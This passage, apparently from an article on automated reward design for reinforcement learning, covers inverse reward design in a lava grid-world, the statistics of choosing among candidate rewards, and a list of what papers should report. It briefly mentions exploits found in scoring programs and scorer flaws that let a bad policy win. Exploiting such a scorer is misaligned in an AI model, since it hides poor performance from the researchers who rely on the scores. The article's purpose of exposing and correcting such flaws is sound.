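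Suppose the training map has grass and dirt but no lava. True rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing lava would all lead to the same behaviour there, so we can't tell from the written reward which one the designer meant. If the robot later meets lava and crossing it saves 2 points' worth of walking, the crossing is worth −8, 2 or 12 points. The average is 2, so a robot that maximises the average reward will cross, while one that plans for the worst case will walk round.

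Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning in a grid world with lava, and their robot entered lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method has other drawbacks. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, it requires solving many planning problems, and the robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad.

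In an automated search, inverse reward design could make a robot more careful in unfamiliar environments, but it wouldn't correct a misspecified fitness function, because working backwards from a selected reward would recover only what that function measures. Every generated reward's score is evidence only about the environments in which the search trained and tested policies.

### Spending 100 training runs

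Suppose a team has enough compute for 100 training runs. It could train 100 candidates once each and keep the one with the highest score. Or it could train 60 candidates once each, retrain the top five six times each, and choose the one with the highest average score over its new runs. It would then use the last 10 runs on tasks that were not part of the search. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples, with standard deviations of 0.03 for true value, 0.03 for scorer-specific gain and 0.05 for noise. It treats candidates as independent, so it ignores feedback between rounds.

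| | 100 candidates, one run each | 60 candidates, then 30 retraining runs and 10 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's reported lead over the average candidate | 0.164 | about 0.095 |
| Lead after many more runs on the same scorer | 0.069 | about 0.083 |
| True lead | 0.034 | about 0.042 |
| Evidence from other tasks | none | five rough comparisons |

The second design gives a much smaller reported lead but a slightly better reward, because retraining the finalists makes it easier to pick the right one. The reported lead is still about 0.012 too high, since the winner was chosen for having the highest of five averages. Six more runs of the winner alone would give an unbiased figure for this scorer. If the noise were only 0.01, searching more widely would be slightly better, with a true lead of about 0.052 against 0.049 for the second design. A few repeated runs at the start would show how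 large the noise is.

The first design shows that one policy scored well, which may be all the team wants. It doesn't show how the reward performs on average or whether it works elsewhere. The second design supports a claim about the reward's average performance on this scorer.

The last 10 runs support only a weak claim about other tasks. They are best used to train the winner and a baseline once each on five new tasks, since repeating one new task five times would leave that task's peculiarities in the result. Under the same assumptions, the average of the five differences has a 95% interval of about ±0.10. If the baseline is as good as the average candidate, the expected difference is 0.042, so the interval will usually include zero. Detecting a gain that small with 80% probability would take about 30 new tasks, or 60 runs. But 10 runs could reveal a winner whose true value is 0.2 below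 average, provided the new tasks' scorers don't have the flaw that let it win.

Neither design tests whether the scorer measures the right thing. Watching random clips from all five finalists can help check this without extra training runs, and the team should do it before looking at the results on the new tasks.

### What a paper should report

A paper that presents a discovered reward or loss should give readers enough to tell these claims apart:

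- how many candidates and restarts the search used, including failed ones, and how many attempts and how much tuning the baseline received;
- the winner's selection score next to its average over new training runs, with every run listed and the rule for choosing checkpoints;
- every test whose results anyone saw before choosing the winner, including tests used to tune settings or prompts;
- the results of all finalists on the final tests, not just the winner's;
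- the learner, simulator, tasks and judge models used in the search, and which of them the final tests changed;
- randomly chosen videos or answers, with blind human ratings where the goal is hard to measure;
- the winning code and the scoring program, with any exploits found and how they were fixed.

Showing that one search method is better than another also requires repeating the whole search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searches for programs that manage mobile networks, runs each of its seven configurations ten times with 64 proposals per run. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of seeds and iterations. When the search is for a reward, ten searches of 100 training runs each would take 1,000 runs per method, so few teams are likely to do this on large tasks. A paper with one search per method can still report how good its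 winning reward is, but it has little evidence that the method would find another as good.
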